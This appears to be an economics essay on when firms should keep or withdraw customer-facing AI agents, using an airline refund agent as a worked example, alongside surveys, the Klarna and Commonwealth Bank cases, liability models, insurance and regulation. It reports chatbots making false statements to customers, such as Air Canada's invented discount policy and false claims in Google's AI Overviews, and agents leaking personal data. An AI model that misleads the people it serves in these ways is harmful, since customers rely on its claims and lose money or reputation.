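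Money already spent can also leave a firm with fewer choices. If the airline has spent this year's technology budget, it can't buy a different agent until next year, so repairing the current one may be the only way to have an agent until then.

Reputation works differently because a decision that is rational for the manager can be bad for the firm. Keil and colleagues cite a 1989 argument by Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut that a manager who stops a failing project reveals something damaging about their judgement, which may make it harder to get another job. The manager may therefore keep the refund agent running despite knowing that it loses money. In a laboratory experiment by Harrison and Harrell, also described by Keil and colleagues, people were more likely to continue a doubtful project when they had private information about its prospects and believed that stopping would harm their reputation.

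### What it costs to go back

The airline can't recover what it has spent on the agent, but it can still avoid the cost of withdrawal, so it should consider that cost when deciding whether to keep the agent running. If the airline has dismissed its refund staff, it has to hire and train replacements. Employees who stayed may have forgotten how to handle unusual fares. Managers have rewritten procedures around the agent, the developer's contract may run for another year, and the complaints system may depend on notes the agent writes after each refund.

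Sinch, a Swedish company that sells communications infrastructure to businesses, has surveyed the effects of failures in customer-facing agents. In the edition of Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 34% of respondents named brand damage as the biggest effect and 33% named a longer queue for customer support. In the North American edition, the figures were 38% and 32%, and Sinch notes that engineers have to diagnose and rebuild the agent after a failure. Brand damage isn't a reason to keep a failing agent, because much of it comes from the failure itself and would continue if the firm kept the agent.

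Suppose that returning to human staff would cost the airline $600,000.

| Cost of going back | Amount |
|---|---|
| Hiring and training refund staff | $300,000 |
| Overtime and late refunds during the changeover | $120,000 |
| Ending the developer's contract early | $100,000 |
| Reconnecting the old refund form to other systems | $80,000 |

The agent has two years of useful life left, and installing a similar one would cost $1 million. Ignoring interest, the airline would install one today only if it expected to save more than $1 million over the two years compared with using staff. But if the agent is already running, the airline should keep it unless it expects to lose more than $600,000.

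| Expected savings over two years, compared with staff | Install it today? | Keep it if it is running? |
|---|---|---|
| $1.2 million | Yes | Yes |
| $200,000 | No | Yes |
| −$400,000 | No | Yes |
| −$800,000 | No | No |

In the third row, the agent is worse than the staff it replaced and the airline would not buy it again, but withdrawing it would cost more than keeping it. The original million dollars doesn't affect that comparison, though to someone outside the firm, keeping the agent would look just like a sunk cost mistake.

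Uncertainty can justify keeping even the agent in the last row, which loses $200,000 every six months. Suppose the airline will learn in six months how well the agent works with a new model. There is an even chance that the agent will save $100,000 or lose $500,000 in each remaining half-year, so the expected result is still a loss of $200,000 per half-year. If the airline waits to find out, it loses $200,000 first, then either gains $300,000 over the remaining half-years or pays $600,000 to withdraw the agent. Its expected loss is $350,000, much less than the $600,000 it would pay to withdraw the agent at once.

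This is the same option value that made Pindyck's firm wait before building a factory, except that here the airline is waiting before giving up its agent. If it withdrew the agent now and the news turned out to be good, getting it back would take another $1 million, which would not be worth spending. Waiting is risky because former refund staff find other jobs, which can make it more expensive to go back to them. But in the example, that cost would have to rise from $600,000 to more than $1.1 million over the six months for immediate withdrawal to be the better choice.

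An ambitious manager can exploit these costs. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who planned to get so much steel and concrete into the ground that "no one in their right mind will stop us". They call this reasoning irrational, but the executive may have been right, because finishing a nearly built power station can be cheaper than any alternative, even if nobody should have started it. Similarly, a manager who dismisses the refund staff in the first month makes the agent harder to withdraw.

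The airline can limit the cost of going back by keeping a few experienced people on refunds and negotiating a contract it can leave at short notice. If these precautions hold that cost to $100,000, the airline should withdraw the agent that loses $400,000. The precautions themselves cost money, and they matter most in the first months, when the airline knows least about the agent.

### How to recognise a sunk cost mistake

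A firm can have good reasons for keeping a disappointing agent, so keeping one proves little. But each explanation predicts something slightly different.

| Reason for keeping the agent | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Bias from sunk costs | Departments that paid more for the same agent keep it longer |
| Information gained from past work | Teams' forecasts of when they will fix a fault are right on average |
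| The manager's reputation | The manager hides error rates, and a successor soon withdraws the agent |
| Cost of going back and option value | Firms persist mainly when withdrawal is expensive and the agent may improve |

Price differences would provide the best evidence because, as in the theatre experiment, they can be unrelated to the quality of what was bought. For example, one department might get a discount only because it signed in the last week of the developer's financial year. A department that paid full price for the same agent would have no good reason to be slower to withdraw it. A change of manager is a less reliable test, because a successor may have their own reasons to make a predecessor's project look bad.

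A firm can check on its own whether its estimates are inflated, as the students' were in the plane experiment. Before each new round of spending, the manager writes down the chance that the agent will reach its target. If agents given a 70% chance reach their targets only 40% of the time, the firm is persisting because of optimism rather than what it has learned.

Keil and colleagues recommend that firms set conditions for stopping at the start of a project, before anyone has money or pride invested in it. They also note that a firm that stops at the first sign of trouble will cancel some projects that would have paid off. For an agent, a high error rate is probably a better reason to stop than a financial loss, because of the early dip in productivity.

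### How often firms withdraw agents

Surveys from 2026 suggest that firms often withdraw AI agents, which they would rarely do if sunk costs determined their decisions. Sinch (2026) reported that 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down a customer communications agent because of a governance failure, a term that covers leaked personal data, false statements to customers and a lack of records showing what the agent did. The figure was 81% among organisations that called their safeguards fully mature. Sinch surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers at large companies in ten countries in January and February 2026, with help from an outside research institute.

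The 74% withdrawal rate in Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) covers only organisations that had already put an agent into use. Only 62% of the companies surveyed had agents in live use. If these are the same group, about 46% of all the companies surveyed had withdrawn one. The breakdown by cause may also come from a small number of answers. The published percentages are exactly what a group of 101 people would produce, though that match could be a coincidence, and one of them differs slightly from the figure in the accompanying text.

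The question also asked whether the company had ever withdrawn an agent, so a company with fifty agents counts if it has withdrawn just one. Suppose each agent independently has a 20% chance of being withdrawn. A company with six agents then has a 74% chance of having withdrawn at least one. According to ITPro's *The AI rollback nobody wants to talk about* (2026), Gartner expects the average very large company to go from fewer than 15 agents in 2025 to more than 150,000 by 2028. At that scale, almost every company would answer yes, even if its agents were very reliable.

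Sinch argues, plausibly, that companies with mature safeguards withdraw more agents because they notice faults that others miss. If nine in ten companies had an agent with a serious fault, and mature companies noticed it 90% of the time and others 80%, then 81% of mature companies and 72% of the others would have withdrawn one. But other explanations fit equally well. Mature companies may just have more agents. With the 20% chance per agent, a company with seven agents has a 79% chance of at least one withdrawal, and a company with eight has an 83% chance. Some companies may also have built their safeguards after an embarrassing failure. Sinch's industry data don't show which explanation is right, since financial services had a withdrawal rate of only 69%, although Sinch links strong safeguards there to more advanced use of agents.

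Sinch sells communications infrastructure, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that satisfaction with such infrastructure predicts success better than investment or mature safeguards do. Its survey also found that 86% of enterprises had evaluated or were evaluating new communications providers.

Greg Carlucci of Gartner told CX Dive, a trade publication on customer service, that the high rate of withdrawals was "almost, in my view, a positive", because some faults appear only when customers use the agent. The value of finding faults this way depends on how much harm they do first, and Sinch's figures do not show how long the faulty agents ran, how many customers they affected or whether companies redeployed the agents after repairs. Without that information, a high rate of withdrawal could mean that companies release poor agents, that they control them well, or both. About one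 in six respondents in Sinch's breakdown gave a lack of auditability as the reason for the withdrawal, which is hard to count as good control.

Cost is another common reason for pulling back. In April and May 2026, KPMG asked 2,145 senior leaders in 20 countries whether they had questioned, delayed or scaled back agents because costs began to outweigh value (*Global AI Pulse Q2 2026*, 2026). According to KPMG's summary, 49% had "delayed or scaled back" agents. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, gives the full breakdown.

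| Response to rising costs | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Scaled back or narrowed the use of agents | 24% |
| Delayed or paused further rollout | 25% |
| Questioned the decision but changed nothing | 22% |
| Costs and value remained in line | 24% |
| Had not yet deployed agents | 5% |

Only the 24% in the first row had reduced their use of agents. An organisation that pauses further rollout may keep every agent it already has. Altogether, 71% had at least questioned whether their agents were worth the cost, and about three in ten of those had changed nothing. Escalation would produce this result, but so would sound decisions like the one in the worked example, where an airline is right to keep an agent it regrets buying.

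KPMG, which sells advice on managing AI, presents these decisions as a sign of discipline, not of falling confidence, and ITPro describes the trend as pruning. KPMG's other results are consistent with that view, since planned spending on AI held steady and 79% of leaders said AI would remain a top investment priority even in a recession. Anushree Verma, an analyst at Gartner, told ITPro that interest in deploying agents was accelerating, but that agents without tangible value would be hard to sustain.

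The KPMG survey also suggests that many organisations would struggle to act quickly. Only 35% of respondents said it was very clear how easily staff could intervene in AI-driven decisions or pause them, and about a quarter said it was unclear or that there were gaps.

Together, the surveys are strong evidence against the idea that firms almost never withdraw an agent, but they are much less informative about the agents still running. Asking only whether a firm has ever withdrawn an agent doesn't show whether it took a week or two years, and the auditors surveyed by Keil and colleagues described projects that had escalated for 21 months on average.

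### Klarna's return to human staff

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known firm that appeared to reverse course. In 2024 it said its customer service agent, built on OpenAI's technology, did the work of 700 people. According to Finextra, Klarna's workforce fell from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year through attrition, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, hoped to reach 2,000.

Fortune (2025) reported in May that Klarna was hiring people again so that customers could always speak to a human. Siemiatkowski conceded that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that this had lowered quality. Klarna began testing a flexible remote workforce, which he compared to Uber's.

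Klarna never withdrew the agent, although news outlets widely described the move as a retreat from AI. OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* reports Siemiatkowski's reply that the headlines were wrong and that the company was giving AI more customer service work. By November 2025, Klarna said the agent did the work of 853 people and had saved $60 million (CX Dive, 2025). Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, said Klarna had cut costs too far and had lost employees with valuable knowledge of the company. She also wondered whether the timing was related to Klarna's plans to go public, which it did that September.

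Klarna's accounts show that customer service and operations cost $50 million in the third quarter of 2025, up from $42 million a year earlier, despite the reported savings. But active customers grew by 32%, so the cost per customer fell by about 10%. In early 2026 Klarna said its headcount had fallen by 49% since the end of 2022. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) describes another agent, announced in November, that finds products and buys them for customers.

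Klarna stopped relying on the agent for cases it handled badly. Leggett's account fits the earlier example of selective review, as the agent handles simple, repetitive questions well and people deal with the rest. The episode is therefore better evidence that Klarna had cut its human staff too far than that the agent had failed.

### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, introduced an AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line in June 2025, according to a Reuters story carried by WSAU. At the end of July, the bank said it would cut 45 customer service jobs. ITPro reports that the bank justified the cuts by saying the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

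But employees told their union that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phone, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the cuts. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It apologised to the 45 employees and let them stay, move to another role or leave with a payment.

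The bank publicly reversed course on staffing, as Klarna did, but did not announce that it was withdrawing the voice bot. The union is an interested party, but the bank's apology supports the union's main point, that the bank had misjudged how many people it still needed. The rise in calls shows that the bank had counted on a saving before checking that it existed. The bot may still have been of some use, since there might have been even more calls without it.

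The bank has continued to expand its use of AI. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA cuts 300 jobs following $5 billion profit* reports that the bank cut about 300 more jobs in February 2026, mostly in technology, but does not attribute these cuts to the voice bot. In May, Commonwealth Bank's *The AI future Australia chooses to build* (2026) said that agents were helping to write fraud rules and fix technical problems, and that more AI services would follow within months.

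Both cases became public because the companies changed their minds, so we can't tell from them how many firms quietly keep an agent that isn't working. They do illustrate how withdrawing an agent gets harder with time. Commonwealth Bank corrected its mistake within about a month, when it could still offer the same 45 people their old jobs. Klarna had let its workforce shrink for much longer and had to recruit new people, who would have lacked the knowledge earlier employees took with them.

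## Who pays when an agent fails and how that changes the release decision

The release rule for a single firm includes only the firm's own gains and losses. But if the airline's refund agent sends money to the wrong accounts, some passengers wait months for their refunds and banks have to try to recover the payments. If the agent works, passengers also benefit because they get their money in a minute instead of a week. Choi and colleagues add both effects to their one-firm model.

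A safe agent still earns the firm 1 each period, but it also gives customers a benefit worth $C$. An unsafe agent still costs the firm $L$, while the total harm to everyone, including the firm, is $D$. Compensation raises $L$ without raising $D$, because it only moves money from the firm to its victims.

### When a firm releases too readily

For society as a whole, the advantage of releasing at once over testing first is

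$$(1-\lambda)(1+C)-\lambda D+\delta\lambda(1-\beta)D$$

This is the firm's own formula with $1+C$ in place of 1 and $D$ in place of $L$. Dividing by $1+C$ and solving for $\lambda$ shows that society gains from immediate release when

$$\lambda<\frac{1}{1+[1-\delta(1-\beta)]\,\frac{D}{1+C}}$$

The firm's limit has the same form, with $L$ in place of $D/(1+C)$. A firm therefore releases too readily if $D/L$ is greater than $1+C$ and too cautiously if $D/L$ is smaller. The right liability is $L=D/(1+C)$. The same substitution works for the limit above which nobody should release the agent at all.

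Suppose $C=1$ and $D=12$, with $L=3$, $\delta=1$ and $\beta=0.8$ unchanged. The airline receives half of the benefit from a safe agent but bears only a quarter of the harm from a faulty one.

| Whose decision | Release at once below | Never release above |
|---|---|---|
| Airline with liability of 3 | 0.294 | 0.625 |
| Society | 0.172 | 0.455 |
| Airline with liability of 6 | 0.172 | 0.455 |
| Airline with liability of 12 | 0.094 | 0.294 |

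At a risk of 25%, the airline expects to gain 0.75 by releasing at once and 0.60 by testing first, so it releases. Society's expected gain is zero from immediate release and 0.90 from testing first. Liability of 6 closes the gap between the airline's interest and society's.

Making the airline pay for all the harm would make it too cautious, because it would bear the whole cost of a fault but receive only half of the benefit. A firm can be too cautious even at the original liability. If total harm were 4 instead of 12, immediate release would be best for society below 0.385, but the airline would release immediately only below 0.294.

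### Why liability does not stop a race

Liability makes a faulty agent more expensive for its developer, but it doesn't reduce the market share the developer gains by releasing before its rival. In the two-firm model, that gain can outweigh the expected loss even if courts set liability correctly.

With perfect tests and the same harm and benefit as before, society wants two developers to wait if the risk is above 14.3%. Liability of 6 gives them the same threshold if they maximise their joint profit. At a risk of 16%, with the earlier correlation of 0.5 and market share of 0.7, a developer that releases early while its rival waits loses an average of 0.12 in the first period but gains market share worth 0.155. Each developer therefore releases early whatever its rival does. Each earns 0.394, but would have earned 0.454 if both had waited.

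Raising liability from 3 to 6 shifts the race towards safer agents, lowering the range of risks at which a race can occur from 25–30.8% to 14.3–18.5%. A court could stop the race at a 16% risk by raising liability to about 7.2, but it would need to know the first-mover advantage to find that figure. The higher liability would also make developers without rivals too cautious.

Choi and colleagues suggest reducing the first-mover advantage instead, for instance through public support for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Giving academic researchers more computing power might also produce more varied models that share fewer faults. A rule that let an airline take its corrections to a new supplier could help too. But governments have few such tools, so they conclude that direct rules on release may be warranted.

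### What courts have decided about chatbots

Courts have so far held companies responsible for what their chatbots tell the public. The 2024 Canadian case Moffatt v. Air Canada resembles the refund example. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts that the airline's chatbot told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount within 90 days after his flight. He sent in the form with a death certificate, but the airline refused to pay.

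Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and that the chatbot's message had linked to the correct rules. The tribunal rejected both defences and awarded damages. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, the passenger had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it negligently gave him false or misleading information, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money. Because negligence depends on whether the company took reasonable care, an airline that had tested and monitored its chatbot might have had a better defence. If so, a company's incentive to test comes from this possible defence as well as from the size of the damages.

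In May 2026 a German appeal court in Hamm reached a similar result. A cosmetic surgery clinic's chatbot had given the clinic's two managing directors specialist titles they did not hold (Eckert, 2026, *Liability for AI*). The court ordered the clinic to stop making the claims, though the judgment was not yet final in June. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) notes that the court, like the Canadian tribunal, refused to treat the chatbot as a third party.

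In June, a Munich court held Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. The summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams, and Google had not corrected them after a formal complaint, according to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* (2026). ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the court found that warning users to check the answers was not enough. Google said it would appeal.

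Three cases are too few to settle the law, and all of them concern false statements, whereas a refund agent also moves money. But Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the same principle should apply to actions and the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it.

Even with clear rules, the airline compensates other people only for harm that leads to a claim. Suppose the total harm is 12, of which 1 falls directly on the airline and 11 on other people. If the airline compensates 18% of the harm to others, its total liability is about 3. To reach the right liability of 6, it would have to compensate about 45%. A passenger who loses $50,000 is much more likely to claim, but few will go to court over a missing $50, so liability is probably too low when the agent makes many small errors.

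### How developers and deployers divide the loss

An airline that has compensated its passengers can try to recover the money from the developer. But software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. If the airline pays $400,000 a year and the agent makes a $5 million payment error, such a cap leaves the airline with at least 92% of the loss.

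A developer can charge more for a safer agent, as Tsoy (2026) shows in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, so it has a reason to find faults even though the cap itself seems to provide little. Tsoy models one developer that supplies a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each company over a fee. The companies decide how much safety training to add, then compete for customers. In the main version of the model, only these companies pay for accidents.

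A deployer's cost for each unit it produces, including accidents, is

$$c=a+\frac{b}{(x+y^r)^s}$$

$x$ is the amount of safety data the deployer collects, and $y$ is the amount the developer collects. The exponent $r$, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the developer's data suits the deployer's task. More data reduces the part of the cost that depends on $b$, at a rate set by $s$, but does not reduce $a$.

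With $r=0.5$, for example, 40,000 examples from the developer are worth 200 of the airline's own. The airline adds examples until the next one would cost more than it saves. If that happens at the equivalent of 300 of its own examples, the airline collects 100. If the developer had collected only 10,000 examples, worth 100, the airline would have collected 200. The agent ends up equally safe, but each airline has to collect the extra examples separately.

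This waste can occur because the developer receives only part of the gain from its safety work. Suppose it charges a fixed subscription and has half of the bargaining power, and that $r$ is again 0.5. As long as the deployers still add data of their own, the developer collects a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's total profit. The deployers would together be willing to pay for more, but they negotiate separately.

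Deployers spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. A safer agent lowers an airline's costs and helps it take customers from its rivals, which benefits that airline but not the industry. If consumers' gains from the market count too, Tsoy's formula implies that three competitors with moderately similar services spend too little on safety, while ten spend too much. This measure leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents, which Tsoy considers only in an appendix.

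Another appendix considers what happens if a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the deployers to the developer. Safety spending and profits stay the same, and the developer charges higher fees. A liability cap would then affect the price of an agent but not its safety. However, this version assumes that the two sides also negotiate how much safety work the deployer will do. If an airline can't tell whether the developer has tested properly, it can't reward good testing with a higher fee, and the division of liability may matter.

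Creating new liability, by contrast, leads both sides to spend more on safety if training can prevent most accidents. If it can't, the extra cost shrinks the business and can reduce safety spending.

Tsoy also finds that minimum safety standards never reduce total safety work, unlike in a 2025 model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, where weak standards can. But a strict standard may lead deployers to do without the AI model or drive its developer out of the market. These results assume identical deployers, perfect enforcement and an AI model that changes costs only modestly, and they exclude catastrophes. Tsoy's model also has no release date, so it can't show whether competing deployers would rush to release.

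### Insurers' retreat from AI risk

The airline might also pass its loss to an insurer. Until recently, ordinary business policies often covered losses from AI because nothing in them excluded it. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that this coverage is ending. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, form CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI.

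A general liability policy of this kind might never have covered a wrong refund, because the loss is purely financial. Professional liability policies are more relevant to the airline, but *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading through those too, and that most clients have not checked their cover.

Insurers have good reason to be cautious because one fault can produce thousands of identical claims. Suppose 1,000 airlines each have a 1% chance a year of losing $5 million through an agent. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, costing $50 million, and will almost never face more than 20. If all the agents run on one model and share one fault, the insurer has a 99% chance each year of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $5 billion. The average cost is the same, but few insurers could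 survive a $5 billion loss.

Insurance exclusions could make deployers more careful. Suppose that a faulty agent would cost the airline 6, and an older policy without the exclusion would pay half. The airline's own loss is then 3, and it releases at once if the risk is below 0.294. With the exclusion, it bears the full loss and releases at once only if the risk is below 0.172. The exclusion has this effect only if the airline knows that it has lost its cover. If it finds out when it makes a claim, it has already taken the risk, and it may not have enough money to compensate everyone.

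Insurance can preserve the incentive to test if insurers charge more for untested agents, but to do so they need evidence about how often agents fail. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply such evidence, said that most companies had not bought AI-specific policies and that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding coverage for it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Kenneally has a commercial interest in saying this, but others in the industry are also worried. John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). A think-tank report in September found that insurers were split over AI, with no clear standard (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is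 covered*).

### Why a tax equal to expected harm falls short

A standard economic remedy for harm to outsiders is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a firm for the costs it imposes on them. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that if the tax underestimates those costs, the firm doesn't pay for part of the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues identify a different problem that remains even if the regulator estimates the harm correctly, which is that developers may believe their products are safer than they are.

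A tax on harm that has already happened works much like liability. In the model, the tax equals the full harm to others, with no reduction for benefits to customers, because the developer captures those benefits in its price. The tax leads to the right decision if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, but an optimistic developer expects to pay too little.

In the refund example, with the right liability of 6, the airline should test first if the risk is above 17.2%. Suppose the true risk is 25% but the airline estimates it at 10%, so it releases the agent immediately. Liability would have to exceed 11.25 to make the airline test first, and a court can't work out that figure without knowing the airline's estimate.

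The regulator could instead charge in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm to others. But the developer would still underestimate the harm to itself. It would also overestimate the chance that a trial will lead to a profitable release, and so run the trial on too many people. Under a mid-range assumption about how quickly trials produce information, a developer that overestimates a trial's benefits relative to its costs by 20% makes the trial 44% too large. The regulator could correct this by taxing optimists more heavily, but developers would then pretend to be pessimists. A single rate for everyone would suit only the average developer.

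Bankruptcy weakens liability further. A start-up that can pay at most 2 before going bankrupt will behave as if $L$ were 2, even if a court might award more. Its limit for immediate release is then 0.385, more than twice society's limit of 0.172.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage procedure. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release its product to everyone or must start with a trial of limited size. After the trial, it approves the product or orders the developer to withdraw it. The regulator does not need to know anything about the developer's beliefs. Financial regulators already use similar supervised trials, known as sandboxes. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted them.

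In the model, this procedure produces the best outcome for society, partly because that outcome is judged by the regulator's own beliefs. If the regulator is too pessimistic, the procedure will hold back good agents.

### Which rules change which part of the decision

Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have begun to make parts of developers' voluntary risk management a legal requirement. The European Union's AI Act goes furthest towards controlling release, banning some uses and providing for sandboxes for testing. Its duties take effect in stages, and Choi and colleagues report that the European Commission has proposed delaying some of them until 2027.

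American states have concentrated on the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law applies similar duties to developers with revenue above $500 million but gives them only 72 hours to report. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

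By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major AI bills, none of which was law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a model it considers dangerous. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so the government could block a particular model without having set rules for all of them. The MONITOR Act would go further by requiring approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

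| Legal instrument | What it changes in the release decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | The firm's own loss from a fault, $L$ | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
| Independent audits | The chance of finding a fault before release, $\beta$, if auditors check the tests | SB 315 (audits from 2028) |
| Incident reports | How soon other firms learn of a fault they may share | SB 53 (in force), RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
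| Power to block a dangerous model | Whether a release can go ahead once the government objects | All three federal proposals |
| Approval before release | Who decides, and whether a developer can gain by going first | MONITOR Act (bill) |
| Supervised trials | How many people a fault can harm while the firm learns | EU AI Act (in stages) |

Requiring a regulator's approval affects a race to release most directly, because a developer can't get ahead by skipping a test that everyone must pass. Incident reports could encourage delay by giving each developer more reason to let a rival release first. Fines under the RAISE Act will probably have little effect on their own, since the $1 million maximum for a first violation is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's revenue. The duty to publish a framework may matter more, because customers, insurers and courts can compare it with what the developer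 did.

Such rules can delay useful agents. In the refund example, forcing the airline to test an agent with a 10% risk costs society 0.84 of a period's savings, while forcing it to test one with a 25% risk gains society 0.90. If the two kinds of agent are equally common, requiring tests for both has almost no net benefit. A regulator can do better if it can tell them apart or if the test is short. Bengio and colleagues call this difficulty an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench ineffective rules and waiting can leave people exposed to harm.

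Another objection, also raised in the debate over Amodei's proposal, is that rules favour large firms. If compliance costs $2 million a year, it takes 0.4% of the revenue of a developer that earns $500 million and 40% of the revenue of one that earns $5 million. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that high compliance costs could stifle innovation. New York's revenue threshold largely answers this objection by exempting small developers. But liability deters firms least when they can't pay for the harm they cause. An airline that buys its refund agent from a start-up in that position will have to examine the developer's tests or run its own.
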